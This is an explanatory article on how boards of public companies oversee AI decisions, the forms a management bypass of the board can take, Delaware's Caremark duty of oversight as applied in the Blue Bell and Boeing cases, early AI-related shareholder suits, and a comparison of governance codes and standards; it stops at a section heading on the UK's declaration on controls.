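# Board oversight of AI decisions in public companies, and how to tell when the board was bypassed

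## Who decides about AI in a public company, and what a bypass of the board is

Board oversight of artificial intelligence is the part of corporate governance in which a company's directors approve, monitor and correct its use of AI. In a public company, one whose shares trade on a stock exchange, the shareholders elect a board of directors. The board often has about ten members, most of whom have other work, and it meets a handful of times a year. It appoints the chief executive, who runs the company day to day with the other officers. Together they are the company's management, and they act under the board's authority.

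Most uses of AI in a company are too small to need the board's attention, but some are not. A bank that uses a model to approve or reject loans may change its risks as much as if it bought a rival. A major AI decision here means a decision to build, buy, deploy or greatly change an AI system whose failure could materially harm the company or others. Shareholders, regulators and journalists often learn of such a decision only after something has gone wrong. To find out whether management bypassed the board, they first have to establish whose decision it was to make.

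### How authority passes from shareholders to management

Roughly two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in Delaware, according to Patrick Meson, a corporate counsel at a New York investment bank. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of a board of directors". The words "or under the direction of" let directors leave others to run the company. Shareholders can usually remove a director by majority vote, with or without cause, though they normally need a cause if directors serve staggered terms. But they have no right to manage daily operations, as Open Casebook's *Board of Directors* explains. An investor who dislikes an AI project can vote against the directors who allowed it, but she can't cancel the project herself.

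The board can also delegate part of its work to a committee of directors, such as the audit or risk committee. In Delaware, a committee may use nearly all the board's powers. The main exceptions are changes to the bylaws and matters that by statute require a shareholder vote. Buying or deploying software is not among the exceptions, so a risk committee with the right mandate can approve an AI system without a vote by the full board.

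The Delaware Supreme Court considered this kind of delegation in 2006, in a case about the Walt Disney Company's hiring of Michael Ovitz as president and his dismissal about a year later with some $130 million in severance. The court rejected the shareholders' argument that a contract so large needed the full board's approval. The full board had chosen Ovitz as president, but the compensation committee's charter gave that committee authority over the terms of his contract, and nothing in the statute required all the directors to decide them. According to Potter Anderson's *Disney Affirmed*, the court also found that the full board did not need to approve the dismissal, which the chief executive, Michael Eisner, had authorized. These holdings depended on Disney's own governing documents, and another company's documents might lead to a different result, but the case shows that a very large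 decision does not necessarily require a vote of the full board.

Many companies mark the boundary with a list of reserved matters, meaning decisions that only the board or one of its committees may take under the company's rules. In PZ Cussons' *Schedule of Matters Reserved for the Board* (2026), from a British consumer-goods company, the executive directors develop the strategy and budget, the board approves them, and the executives then carry them out. The online card seller Moonpig is more specific. Under Moonpig Group's *Schedule of Matters Reserved to the Board* (2026), the board decides on capital projects above £12 million, large-scale redundancies and changes to contracts for business-critical IT systems, along with anything else likely to have a material impact on the group. AI does not appear on the list. An AI project would reach Moonpig's directors because of what it cost, whom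 it displaced or what it might do to the business, and a project that met none of these tests would stay with management. (How a company should set such thresholds is a later subject.)

Some writers would give boards a larger share of AI decisions. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the choice to deploy AI, or not to, "squarely within directors' purview" as a matter of strategy. Meson argues that adopting an AI tool is a governance decision even when it looks like routine purchasing. But the 2026 paper describes AI adoption as a continuum, from software that summarizes meetings to agents that run whole operations, and Meson mainly has in mind a duty to set up and supervise controls. Both arguments are better read as being about the far end of that range, and about what directors owe the company when they don't make the decision themselves, than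 as calls for directors to vote on every tool.

### Approving, being told, and overseeing the system

In a hypothetical example, a listed bank employs 300 loan officers to judge applications from small businesses. Management wants a model to make those judgments instead, with a few officers kept on to hear appeals. The board could have any of three roles in this decision.

The board could approve the decision. In that case, management may prepare the project, negotiate with the vendor and run tests, but may not switch the model on until directors have voted. The law sometimes imposes this role. Article 189 of *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013), in its 2019 text, required a bank's management body or a designated committee, together with senior management, to approve all material aspects of the bank's rating processes, the methods it uses to grade borrowers' risk.

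Alternatively, management could make the decision and report it to the board, before or after the launch as the rules require. Directors can ask questions, and they can step in because management acts under their direction. If they say nothing, they have let stand a decision that management had the authority to make, but they have not approved the model.

In the third role, directors oversee the system under which other people decide. They might never hear of this model. They would have approved a policy on who may authorize models, what tests a model must pass and how much risk the bank will accept, and they would check from time to time that the policy works. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects roughly this. Its *Overview of the principles* asks boards to set the bank's appetite for model risk, approve the policy and appoint an accountable person. The PRA's *Model risk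 management principles for banks* (2023) applies this expectation to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital.

American federal guidance on bank models now assigns the board none of these roles. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that on April 17, 2026, three bank regulators withdrew their 2011 guidance, which set detailed expectations for boards. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, calls for clear roles and accountability but does not mention a bank's board of directors. It is not enforceable and excludes generative and agentic AI. Meson's article still relies on the 2011 text for "board-level visibility" of critical models. If the invented bank is American, the board's role in the lending model will therefore depend mostly on the bank's own rules.

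The three roles can overlap. For example, a board may approve the policy, hear about most models and vote on a few. But anyone investigating a decision has to know which role applied to it. Suppose a shareholder obtains a year of board records and finds no vote on the lending model. That is a serious finding if the board's role was to approve the model, but there was no reason to expect a vote if its role was to oversee the policy.

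### The forms a bypass can take

Management bypasses the board when it makes a major AI decision without the board approval or report required by law or the company's own rules, or when it misleads the board before making the decision. If no approval or report was required, the decision is a bypass only if management misled the board. Whether a decision is a bypass does not depend on its quality, so management may have bypassed the board even if the lending model it adopted makes better loans than the loan officers did.

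The clearest kind of bypass occurs when management makes a decision reserved for the board or one of its committees without getting approval. Suppose a bank's rules require the risk committee to approve any change in how the bank decides on more than a tenth of its lending. In March, the head of lending starts using an AI model for small-business loans, which make up a fifth of lending, without going to the committee. If the committee votes in June to keep the model, it has accepted the result, but management still bypassed the committee in March.

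Under the Delaware Code's default rules, three members of a five-member committee make a quorum, and two of those three can approve a decision. The committee can also act without meeting if all its members consent in writing or electronically, so the lack of a meeting does not prove that the committee did not approve the decision. A phone call in which the committee's chair tells the chief executive to go ahead is not an approval. Neither is the chief executive's own knowledge of the plan, even though chief executives commonly sit on the board.

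In the second form, management owes the board a report and never makes it. The bank's rules might let the chief risk officer approve the model but require her to inform the committee before launch, and she does not. A recent Australian case, which did not involve AI, shows how a court can divide the blame for this kind of failure. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) sued former directors and officers of Star Entertainment, a listed casino company, over their handling of money-laundering risks. In March 2026, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*, the court found that the former chief executive had failed to tell the board about gamblers' improper use of Chinese bank cards, and that the former chief legal and risk officer had failed to inform the board properly about a gambling promoter. It cleared all seven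 non-executive directors. The judge later fined both executives and barred them from managing companies, one for six years and the other for seven. ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* includes his finding that the legal chief was "required to report such matters to the Board but failed to do so". Both executives filed appeals in July 2026.

A report can also arrive too late to matter. Suppose the chief risk officer tells the committee about the lending model in September, after the bank has signed a five-year contract and 250 loan officers have left. The useful test is whether directors could still have refused the plan or changed it on realistic terms when they heard of it. This is a matter of degree, so people will disagree about some cases. Whether a report is late also depends on the rule. If the rule requires only a summary after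 each quarter, a September report on a July launch may be on time even if the directors can do little about the launch by then.

The last form is the misleading report, which is the hardest to see from outside because the paperwork can look complete. The committee receives a paper in February, discusses it and votes yes. The paper describes a tool that "supports" loan officers, when management intends to replace them, and omits a test in which the model wrongly rejected many young firms. The system the bank then deploys is not the one the directors approved. Delaware's statute protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them, so a misleading paper tends to shift the blame toward whoever wrote or presented it.

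Management can give the board a document without properly informing it, because an important fact may be buried deep in the pack. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* recounts how Star's non-executive directors argued that management had failed to give them the information they needed and that key details lay deep in lengthy board packs. The directors won. Directors are still supposed to read what they receive, and not every buried fact is a deception. An investigator should look at where in the pack a warning appeared and how the covering summary described it.

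### Oversight gaps and proper delegation

Suppose instead that the bank's rules require only decisions on new products and spending above $20 million to go to directors. The lending model costs $2 million a year, small-business loans are an old product, and the bank has no policy on models. The head of lending switches the model on, and the board learns of it from a newspaper.

This is an oversight gap. Nobody broke a rule, because no rule or channel existed to bring the decision to the board. While a bypass is primarily management's failure, a gap raises the question of why directors set up no channel. Delaware's duty of oversight, also called the Caremark duty, requires directors to try in good faith to set up a reporting system and to heed what it reports.

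Gaps like this are easy to imagine because the usual triggers for board approval predate AI. AIB's *Schedule of Matters Reserved to the Board* (2025), from one of Ireland's largest banks, covers strategic plans, budgets, major acquisitions, spending above delegated limits, risk appetite and designated risk policies, but does not list AI. That alone does not establish a gap at AIB, since one of those risk policies could well cover AI models. A catch-all like Moonpig's, for any decision with a material impact, narrows the gap further. But it also makes a gap harder to distinguish from a bypass, because someone in management has to judge the impact beforehand. A year later, it will be hard to tell a manager who honestly thought a project was minor from one who preferred not to ask the board.

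Proper delegation can look like a bypass from outside, because in both cases a model is in use and the board hasn't voted on it. But with delegation, the directors chose the arrangement. Suppose the bank's board has approved a policy that lets the chief risk officer authorize any lending model that passes independent tests, as long as the risk committee gets a summary each quarter. She authorizes the model and includes it in the next summary. Some directors may be startled to learn that software now does the work of 300 people, but she did not bypass the board. If the model had failed its tests and the policy sent failures to the committee, she would have had no authority to approve it, and doing so would have been a bypass.

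### What outsiders can see of a board's work

To tell these outcomes apart, an investigator needs to know what the rule was and what people did. Public records document the rule much better than what people did.

A US public company files a proxy statement before each shareholder meeting, describing its board and the matters up for a vote. It also publishes an annual report, and listed companies generally post the charters of their main committees, which state each committee's purpose. British and Irish companies often publish their reserved matters as well. The Chartered Governance Institute's *Matters reserved for the board* quotes an older wording of the UK's governance code that called for "a formal schedule" of them. These lists have to be read with the committee documents because some matters appear only there. For example, the British magazine publisher Future plc's *Schedule of matters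 reserved for the Board* (2025) refers readers to the committees' terms of reference for matters the board considers suitable to delegate.

Even the rules are only partly public. AIB reserves spending decisions to its board in line with a policy on delegated limits, but the schedule gives no amounts, so an outsider can't tell how large a spending decision must be to need board approval.

The records of what happened are mostly private. They include the minutes (the official written record of a board or committee meeting), the papers directors received beforehand, and related emails. Delaware companies must have an officer who records the meetings, but they don't have to publish the minutes. A shareholder who wants them normally has to make a books-and-records demand, which is a legal request to inspect company documents. In an earlier opinion in the Disney case, the Delaware Court of Chancery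 said that making such a demand at the outset might have avoided expensive procedural fights.

Minutes can also be incomplete. Disney's shareholders pointed out that the minutes of a key committee meeting in September 1995 recorded no discussion of the grounds on which Ovitz could leave with his full payout. After a trial with live witnesses, the trial court found that the committee's members had been adequately informed, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld that finding. It added that under best practice the members would have received a spreadsheet of the possible payouts, which would later have been attached to the minutes as an exhibit. The court said this would have prevented any dispute over what they knew and when.

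## The legal minimum for directors' oversight

Under Delaware's duty of oversight, directors who leave an oversight gap are liable only if they acted in bad faith. That standard is much easier to meet than most people's idea of good governance, and shareholders who sue for a breach usually lose. Courts developed the duty over thirty years in cases about health care, banking, ice cream and airplanes, and lawyers have to reason from those cases to work out what it requires for AI.

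### Two grounds for liability, and the need for bad faith

In 1996 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the trial court for most disputes inside Delaware companies, reviewed a settlement involving the health care company Caremark International. Caremark employees had allegedly paid doctors illegally for referring patients, and shareholders blamed the directors for not noticing. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure a system exists to report such problems to them. He also called the claim that directors failed in this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

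The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in 2006 in *Stone v. Ritter*, a case about a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions. Under the ruling, directors are liable if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", or if they set up a system and then consciously failed to monitor it. Courts apply the second ground for liability to directors who saw a red flag and knowingly did nothing.

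Suppose a bank replaces 300 loan officers with a model. If the board never set up any system for reporting to it about models, a shareholder could sue over that failure. If the directors received a report that the model was illegally rejecting applicants and left it running, she could sue over their failure to act on that red flag.

A shareholder who sues directors for failed oversight must show that they acted in bad faith. Delaware directors owe their company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. Gross negligence, which in this setting means something close to recklessness, breaches the duty of care, but Delaware lets a company's charter spare directors from paying damages for it. Bad faith breaches the duty of loyalty, and directors can be liable for damages whatever the charter says. Under *Stone v. Ritter*, directors act in bad faith when they know they are not doing their job. In *In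 re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026), Judge Morgan Zurn quoted an earlier ruling on the "vast difference" between a flawed effort to do one's duties and a conscious disregard of them. A bank board that reads about a faulty model, discusses it and orders a feeble remedy has probably met the legal minimum.

Poor oversight harms the company, so the claim belongs to the company, and the directors normally decide whether to bring it. To file a derivative suit without asking them, the shareholder must also set out specific facts showing that a majority of them could not fairly decide whether to sue, usually because they would probably be liable themselves. She has to do this before she can question witnesses, so she relies heavily on minutes and board papers obtained through a books-and-records demand. Most rulings on the duty therefore decide only whether a complaint may go ahead,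 and at that stage the judge assumes that its specific allegations are true.

### Mission-critical risk, and the duty of officers

Three people died in a listeria outbreak caused by ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. Shareholders sued the company's directors, and in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. The case is the source of the idea that boards must watch "mission critical" risks with special care. Food safety was such a risk for Blue Bell because the company made only ice cream, and the court held that the board's oversight of such a risk "must be more rigorously exercised".

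The court found no sign of a board-level system for overseeing food safety in the facts alleged. No committee handled food safety, no process required management to report on it, and the board had no schedule for discussing it and gave no sign in its meetings of doing so regularly. Management received worrying reports before the deaths, but the minutes did not show that directors heard about them. The directors heard some good news about food safety, while important reports that "presented a much different picture" stayed with management.

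Blue Bell had complied with some food regulations, but the court did not accept this as proof that the board had its own oversight system. By the same reasoning, if nobody told a company's directors about the dangers of its AI product, a passed regulator's test or a vendor's certificate would not prove that the board had such a system.

*Marchand* made bad faith easier to infer when a board has done nothing about the risk most central to the company's business, but it did not lower the bad-faith requirement. Directors still have wide discretion over how to design an oversight system, and Zurn has warned against treating the facts in *Marchand* as a checklist.

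The duty now covers officers too. In January 2023 the Court of Chancery let a claim proceed against McDonald's former head of human resources, whom shareholders accused of ignoring sexual harassment. The court held that officers must set up reporting systems and respond to red flags, normally within their own area, and must pass serious warnings upward. This matters when management bypasses the board, because the person who knew about the danger is often an officer. At the bank, a chief risk officer who deliberately hid the model's failed test from the risk committee could be liable even if the directors were not.

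Shareholders will still find it hard to sue officers. Officers owe their duty to the company, so the board usually decides whether to sue them. In the 2026 Boeing case, Zurn dismissed the claims against thirteen officers because she had found that the directors could fairly make that decision.

### Breaking the law and taking a business risk

Delaware courts treat a warning that the company is breaking the law very differently from a warning that its plans are risky. Directors may not let the company break the law, however profitable that would be, but they have wide discretion over how much lawful risk to take. Zurn quoted a 2023 ruling that "business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white". Courts draw this distinction because a judge who knows how a risk turned out can rarely say fairly whether it was sensible to take.

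The closest precedents for AI may be the cybersecurity cases. Shareholders sued the directors of the software company SolarWinds after hackers used its products to reach its customers. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2022. The judge reasoned that how much to spend on stopping criminals is a business judgment where no statute or regulation sets the required level of protection. He added that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case that might.

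The duty of oversight leaves a gap where AI is legal but dangerous. Suppose a payments company wants to let AI agents move customers' money without human approval. Its engineers tell the board that there is a 2% chance each year that the agents will cause losses large enough to bankrupt the company. No law forbids the launch. The directors discuss the estimate, decide that the profits justify the risk and approve the launch. If the agents then bankrupt the company, the directors have probably not breached the duty of oversight, because they knew about a lawful risk and chose to take it. This is true even if customers lose money, since directors owe the duty to the company and its shareholders. If the law had required human approval for such payments, the directors would have been voting to break it.

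Directors' duty of oversight may cover more AI harms than it seems to. AI that injures or cheats people may break laws on product safety, consumer protection or discrimination, even if those laws never mention AI. The duty may also extend to some lawful dangers, though the rulings Zurn cited differ on this. One defines red flags as signs that the company "was violating the law or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", while another requires "legal violations so obvious and material" that ignoring them amounts to bad faith. A warning that a lawful AI system is about to ruin the company could meet the first definition but not the second. A board that knowingly set up no way of hearing about such a danger would be in a weaker position than one that heard of it and took the risk. *Marchand* doesn't settle how a court would treat the first board, because it concerned food safety, which was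 heavily regulated.

### Boeing's flight software and its missing bolts

Zurn has applied this law to Boeing's board twice. She let one shareholder suit proceed in 2021 and dismissed another in 2026. Together, the decisions show more clearly than any single case what directors must do.

The earlier suit concerned software on the 737 MAX, an update of an older plane with larger engines. The board approved the plane in August 2011. Three people who attended the meeting said that no director asked how the engines would affect safety. The board then authorized the chief executive to settle the final specifications and build the plane without returning to the board. According to Zurn's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), the new engines tended to tilt the plane's nose too far up, so Boeing added a program, MCAS, that pushed the nose down.

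MCAS originally acted only when it detected both a steep angle and a strong vertical acceleration. In 2016 Boeing changed it to act on the angle alone, which it read from one external sensor. More than 216 incident reports between 2004 and 2019 involved failures of that type of sensor. Boeing found in an internal analysis that MCAS could cause a catastrophe if pilots took more than ten seconds to respond, but assumed they would respond within four. Nothing in the records suggested that directors learned of any of this before a 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018. Another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

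MCAS was conventional software, but the same thing could easily happen with AI. A board approves a product, and engineers later change how its automated part behaves, making the product far more dangerous without anyone telling the directors. Before the first crash, the failure at Boeing was largely an oversight gap, because the board had delegated the decisions and had not asked for safety reports.

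The complaints described very different boards:

| | Before and after the 737 MAX crashes (claim survived, 2021) | Before and after the door-plug accident (claim dismissed, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | No committee had responsibility for airplane safety. The audit committee, which handled risk, concentrated on finance. | A safety committee of independent directors with relevant expertise met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. |
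| Board agenda | The board set aside no regular time for airplane safety until April 2019. | Directors discussed airplane safety at every board meeting. |
| Management's reports | The chief executive reported when he chose to, mainly about production, sales and publicity. | Managers reported regularly on incidents, defects and compliance, and aimed to report serious incidents within 24 hours or as soon as practicable. |
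| Employees' warnings | The internal safety review process had no link to the board. | The board and its committees received updates on a program for confidential safety reports. |
| Bad news | Managers knew about the dangers of MCAS but told the board the plane was safe. | Directors heard about defects, inexperienced workers and poor records, and about management's efforts to fix them. |
| Response to the accident | The board first convened 25 days after the Indonesian crash, on an optional call. In February 2019 it decided to delay any investigation. | The safety committee met within a day, and some members planned to join a factory inspection, which took place 13 days after the accident. |

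In 2021 Zurn held that shareholders could proceed on both grounds: that the board had no system for monitoring airplane safety, and that it had ignored a red flag. The Indonesian crash was in the news, so directors did not need an internal system to learn of it. A *Wall Street Journal* article also accused Boeing of withholding information about MCAS. One director forwarded a summary of the article to the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, who told the board that the article was false. The records showed no director pressing him further.

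She also found direct evidence that the directors knew they were falling short. Five days after the second crash, director Arthur Collins sent an email proposing that the board devote an entire meeting to quality, adding that he had opened every board meeting at another company with product safety. Another director, David Calhoun, told newspapers that the board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the planes. The company's records contradicted him, and Zurn inferred that he knew what the board should have done. The inference from Collins's email is weaker, because a director who suggests an improvement after a disaster may have recognized the failure only then.

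No court tested these facts at trial. The directors stressed in *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification* that Zurn had ruled early and on a partial record. But that record ran to more than 630,000 pages, and she thought it reasonable to infer that if it contained no evidence helpful to the directors on a point, none existed. Omissions from the minutes therefore counted against them. The parties agreed to settle in November 2021. Boeing received $237.5 million and promised governance reforms, including a minimum of three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety.

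The reforms did not prevent another accident. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and had not put them back or recorded their removal. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Federal regulators later alleged 97 violations of their rules. Shareholders sued again, and this time 95 pages of their complaint described warnings that had reached the board.

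Zurn held that none of these warnings was a red flag. She reasoned that reports of an inexperienced workforce and defective parts from suppliers described business risks, and that reports of debris left in planes and unapproved parts had no proven link to the accident. Other warnings did describe breaches of the rules, but management was already working on them. For example, workers had been wrongly certifying that they had completed manufacturing steps, and Boeing had studied the causes and added training. According to the 2023 report, this had not brought "meaningful improvement", but Zurn saw no sign that the directors had to step in.

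Her treatment of the missing records is harder to accept as a matter of good oversight. Boeing had to record the removal and replacement of parts, but the workers had not done so for the bolts. The directors' reports mentioned that the regulator had sent investigation letters and compliance notices, but the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what these were about, which helped to defeat the claim. A vague report may therefore protect directors better than a clear one, unless they deliberately avoid asking for details.

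The shareholders also argued that Boeing's directors had knowingly set production targets that the company could not meet safely or legally. Courts have previously allowed such a claim against the leaders of Massey Energy, a coal company accused of flouting mine-safety laws to save money. Zurn found nothing comparable at Boeing, which had repeatedly delayed its production increases.

The contrast between the two Boeing cases is strong evidence about the value of reporting, but the cases also differed in other ways. Yim, Cohen and Weiden point out in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that the board had spent years overhauling its safety systems, and that the second accident caused only minor injuries. A judge might look harder at the same reports if hundreds of people had died.

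### When AI is mission critical, and what would be a red flag

In both *Marchand* and the 2021 Boeing decision, the mission-critical matter was the safety of a product the company depended on, and outside regulators oversaw it. Neither court asked whether a particular tool was mission critical. MCAS mattered at Boeing because it could crash a plane. The useful question about an AI system is therefore what it controls.

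A robotaxi company's driving software would almost certainly qualify, since the company's main product is unsafe if the software is. There is a good argument that the bank's lending model qualifies too, because it decides on a fifth of the bank's lending and laws against discrimination apply to its decisions. A program that summarizes the bank's meetings would not qualify, even if it used a more advanced model. Courts have given little guidance on the many systems that are important to a company but not central to its survival, such as a retailer's pricing software.

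If this reading is right, a board does not need an AI committee to meet the legal minimum. A robotaxi company could send reports about its driving software to an existing safety committee. But those reports would have to cover the software's failures and major changes, which a general report on road safety might omit.

Courts apply a strict test for red flags. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), the warning must clearly signal illegality or impending damage to the company, directors must consciously ignore it, and it must relate closely to the harm that follows. At the bank, a quarterly chart that colors "AI risk" red would probably fail this test. So would a finding that the model makes more mistakes about young firms, if no law protects those firms. A regulator's letter to the risk committee stating that the model illegally rejects women would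 be a much stronger warning. If the committee left the model unchanged and the bank later paid a large fine for that discrimination, a shareholder could plausibly claim that the directors had acted in bad faith.

A public accident can also be a red flag, as the Indonesian crash was. Suppose a robotaxi kills a pedestrian and newspapers report that its software ignored people outside crosswalks. Directors who read this and accepted the chief executive's assurance without asking questions would be in much the same position as Boeing's directors in November 2018.

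Whistleblowers' warnings are less certain to count as red flags. Yim and colleagues describe a 2025 decision about Regions Bank in which Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick accepted a disgruntled former executive's complaint as a red flag. She also held that several weak warnings could together amount to a red flag. Under that approach, a resignation letter, a failed test and a run of customer complaints about the same model might be enough. Zurn largely assessed the warnings about Boeing by category and found each insufficient.

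*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) considers how existing law might apply to AI. It notes that companies often cannot tell why a model behaved as it did, which makes it harder to monitor the model and investigate accidents. This could help directors in court, because a shareholder who can't explain why a model failed will struggle to link the failure to an earlier warning. But if a board knows that management cannot explain a mission-critical system, the board would be unwise to rely on reports that assume management can.

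### The first claims about AI

Bongiorno and colleagues reported in May 2026 that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim based on AI risk. Akerman lawyers wrote in Law360's *Operational AI Washing* that there was still no final decision, and none appears to have followed by early December 2026. Scholars also rely on the older cases. Pierluigi Matera's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, starts from the two grounds in *Caremark* and *Stone*. The Court of Chancery has ruled on false claims about AI, but in a fraud case. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) explains that a company may be liable if it attracts investment by presenting a nonworking AI product as working.

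A shareholder suit over Alphabet's AI training could produce one of the first rulings on directors' oversight of AI. Phil Rosen filed *Rosen v. Pichai* in a federal court in California on November 11, 2026, against 13 directors and officers of Alphabet, Google's parent company. According to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026), he alleges that they adopted "an unlawful business strategy" of training AI on pirated datasets and extracting people's voiceprints without the notice and consent that Illinois law requires. He says earlier lawsuits, including a biometric case that Google settled for $100 million, put them on notice. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports that he accuses the board of ignoring red flags amid a "tidal wave of litigation". He wants damages for Alphabet and better oversight of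 its compliance with copyright and biometric law.

No court has tested these allegations, which by Rosen's own account rest mostly on his lawyers' investigation. His theory avoids the problem of business risk because he accuses the directors of breaking the law rather than of taking too many chances. But a lawsuit is only an accusation, and directors may honestly believe the company will win it. Rosen will probably need evidence that they knew the training was illegal, or that they knowingly chose what he calls an "ask forgiveness not approval" approach. Shareholders have little other recourse at Alphabet, where directors and officers together hold 54.3% of the votes, according to the complaint.

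In an opinion article, *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door*, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Steven Tian (2026) similarly argue that directors of Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, missed red flags about Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. In October 2025 *The New York Times* reported suspicions that Megaspeed was helping China evade American export restrictions. In May 2026 a short seller, an investor who profits if a share price falls, alleged that Megaspeed's head had unusually close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia says a review found no evidence of diverted chips, and Huang has called the dealings normal.

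Sonnenfeld and Tian ask who carried out that review, whether independent directors received it and whether the board ever discussed Megaspeed. These are the right questions, since export controls are law and the warnings were public. But the article contains no evidence of what the directors did, and the minutes might show that they investigated thoroughly. Sonnenfeld and Tian also write that boards cannot simply trust management even about risks that were "unforeseeable or unanticipated". That goes further than the law, because directors cannot consciously disregard a danger they had no reason to foresee.

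### Whether the standard is too lenient

Delaware's courts seemed to have been more accommodating of oversight claims for a number of years before the 2026 Boeing decision, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026). Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) recounts the Court of Chancery's refusal to dismiss claims involving Teligent in September 2025. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) describes a later ruling that ignoring clear signs of sexual misconduct can breach the duty of oversight. In the Regions Bank case, directors had not ignored the warnings, but they took a year and a half to end an illegal practice while they planned how to replace the revenue. McCormick thought this could be bad faith. Yim and colleagues read the Boeing decision as a turn back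 toward the older, stricter view.

Those who welcome the turn think plaintiffs have been stretching the duty, as the title of Yehonatan Shiman's *How Caremark Has Become Oversized* (2026) suggests. Their best argument is that if every report of a problem could later serve as proof of bad faith, directors would have reason to ask for fewer reports. Zurn worried that the shareholders' theory would turn good practice "into evidence of disloyalty". In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026), the law firm Wachtell Lipton adds that Delaware requires directors to make a good-faith effort, not to be omniscient or infallible. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) notes that other states have been urging companies to leave Delaware, arguing that it is too hard on directors. Both firms advise companies and their boards, so their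 approval of the decision is unsurprising.

The opposing argument is that directors can satisfy the duty without making anyone safer. Boeing's board received reports on false certifications for years while the problem persisted, and after the accident federal investigators found "systemic nonconformance issues". If regular reports and evidence of effort are enough, a company can protect its directors by producing more paperwork. An AI company could do the same with monthly charts of test results that never lead anyone to delay a launch.

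Both arguments have force. There are good reasons not to make directors personally pay for honest mistakes, and a negligence standard would invite judges to second-guess every failed product. But a board can win in court without having overseen its company well. The lenient standard also matters more for AI than for airplanes, because regulators have written far fewer detailed rules for AI, so more of its dangers count as business risks.

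Oversight claims so rarely reach trial that nobody can say with confidence how the bad-faith test would work on a full record. On July 16, 2025, a trial began over an $8 billion claim that Meta's directors and officers had failed to protect users' privacy. Shiman calls it perhaps the first oversight trial involving a director of a public company. The parties settled on the second day, so the court never decided whether anyone had acted in bad faith. Blue Bell's current and former directors went through a full trial in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) reported that several days of testimony about the company's reporting system had surprised the court, but still described a win for the directors as highly probable.

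## Governance codes, standards and sector rules that apply to AI

Delaware's duty of oversight lets directors design their own reporting system. Governance codes, management standards and sector rules are more specific. A governance code describes how the board of a listed company should work. A management standard describes how any organization should control an activity, such as its use of AI. Sector rules set out what regulators expect of firms such as banks and insurers.

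A governance code or sector rule can require management to take an AI decision to the board, and management bypasses the board if it doesn't. But many of these codes and rules only require "the company" to manage AI well, and management can comply with them without telling any director.

The rules, codes and standards that apply to AI differ in legal force. The EU AI Act is law. Most governance codes work on a "comply or explain" basis, which lets a company depart from a provision if it publishes its reasons. A bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance may break no law, but it can expect the supervisor to question it closely at the next inspection. Management standards are voluntary unless a contract or regulation makes them compulsory.

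Ten of the main instruments make very different demands on directors:

| Instrument | Who it covers | What the board itself should do | Force | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance (2023) | Governments and regulators that write national rules | Guide strategy, oversee major capital spending, review risk policies | Non-binding | Nothing about a particular company |
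| UK Corporate Governance Code (2024) | Companies in two London listing categories | Review internal controls each year and declare whether the material ones worked | Comply or explain; listing rules compel the explanation | A declaration in the annual report, from 2027 |
| King V (South Africa, 2025) | Organizations that claim to apply it | Approve technology policies; oversee AI, including human override | "Apply and explain" | A disclosure on how the organization applied the code |
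| ISO/IEC 38507 (2022) | Any organization that chooses it | Govern the organization's use of AI | Voluntary guidance; no certificate | Usually nothing |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Any organization that chooses it | Little, since its duties fall on "top management" | Voluntary; certifiable | A certificate and its scope |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (US, 2023) | Any organization that chooses it | Share responsibility for governance, with no specific approvals | Voluntary; no certificate | Usually nothing |
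| US bank guidance on model risk (2026) | Banks, for models other than generative and agentic AI | Nothing specific | Unenforceable guidance | Nothing |
| US insurance commissioners' model bulletin (2023) | Insurers in states that have issued it | Hold to account the senior managers who run the AI program | State guidance on existing law | Little; regulators can inspect the program |
| Singapore's AI risk guidelines (draft of November 2025) | Financial institutions | Oversee the framework for AI risk | Supervisory guidelines | Little |
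| EU AI Act, duties of deployers (2024) | Companies that use high-risk AI in the EU | Nothing by name | Law, but postponed to December 2027 or later | Notices to affected workers and individuals |

### The UK's declaration on controls

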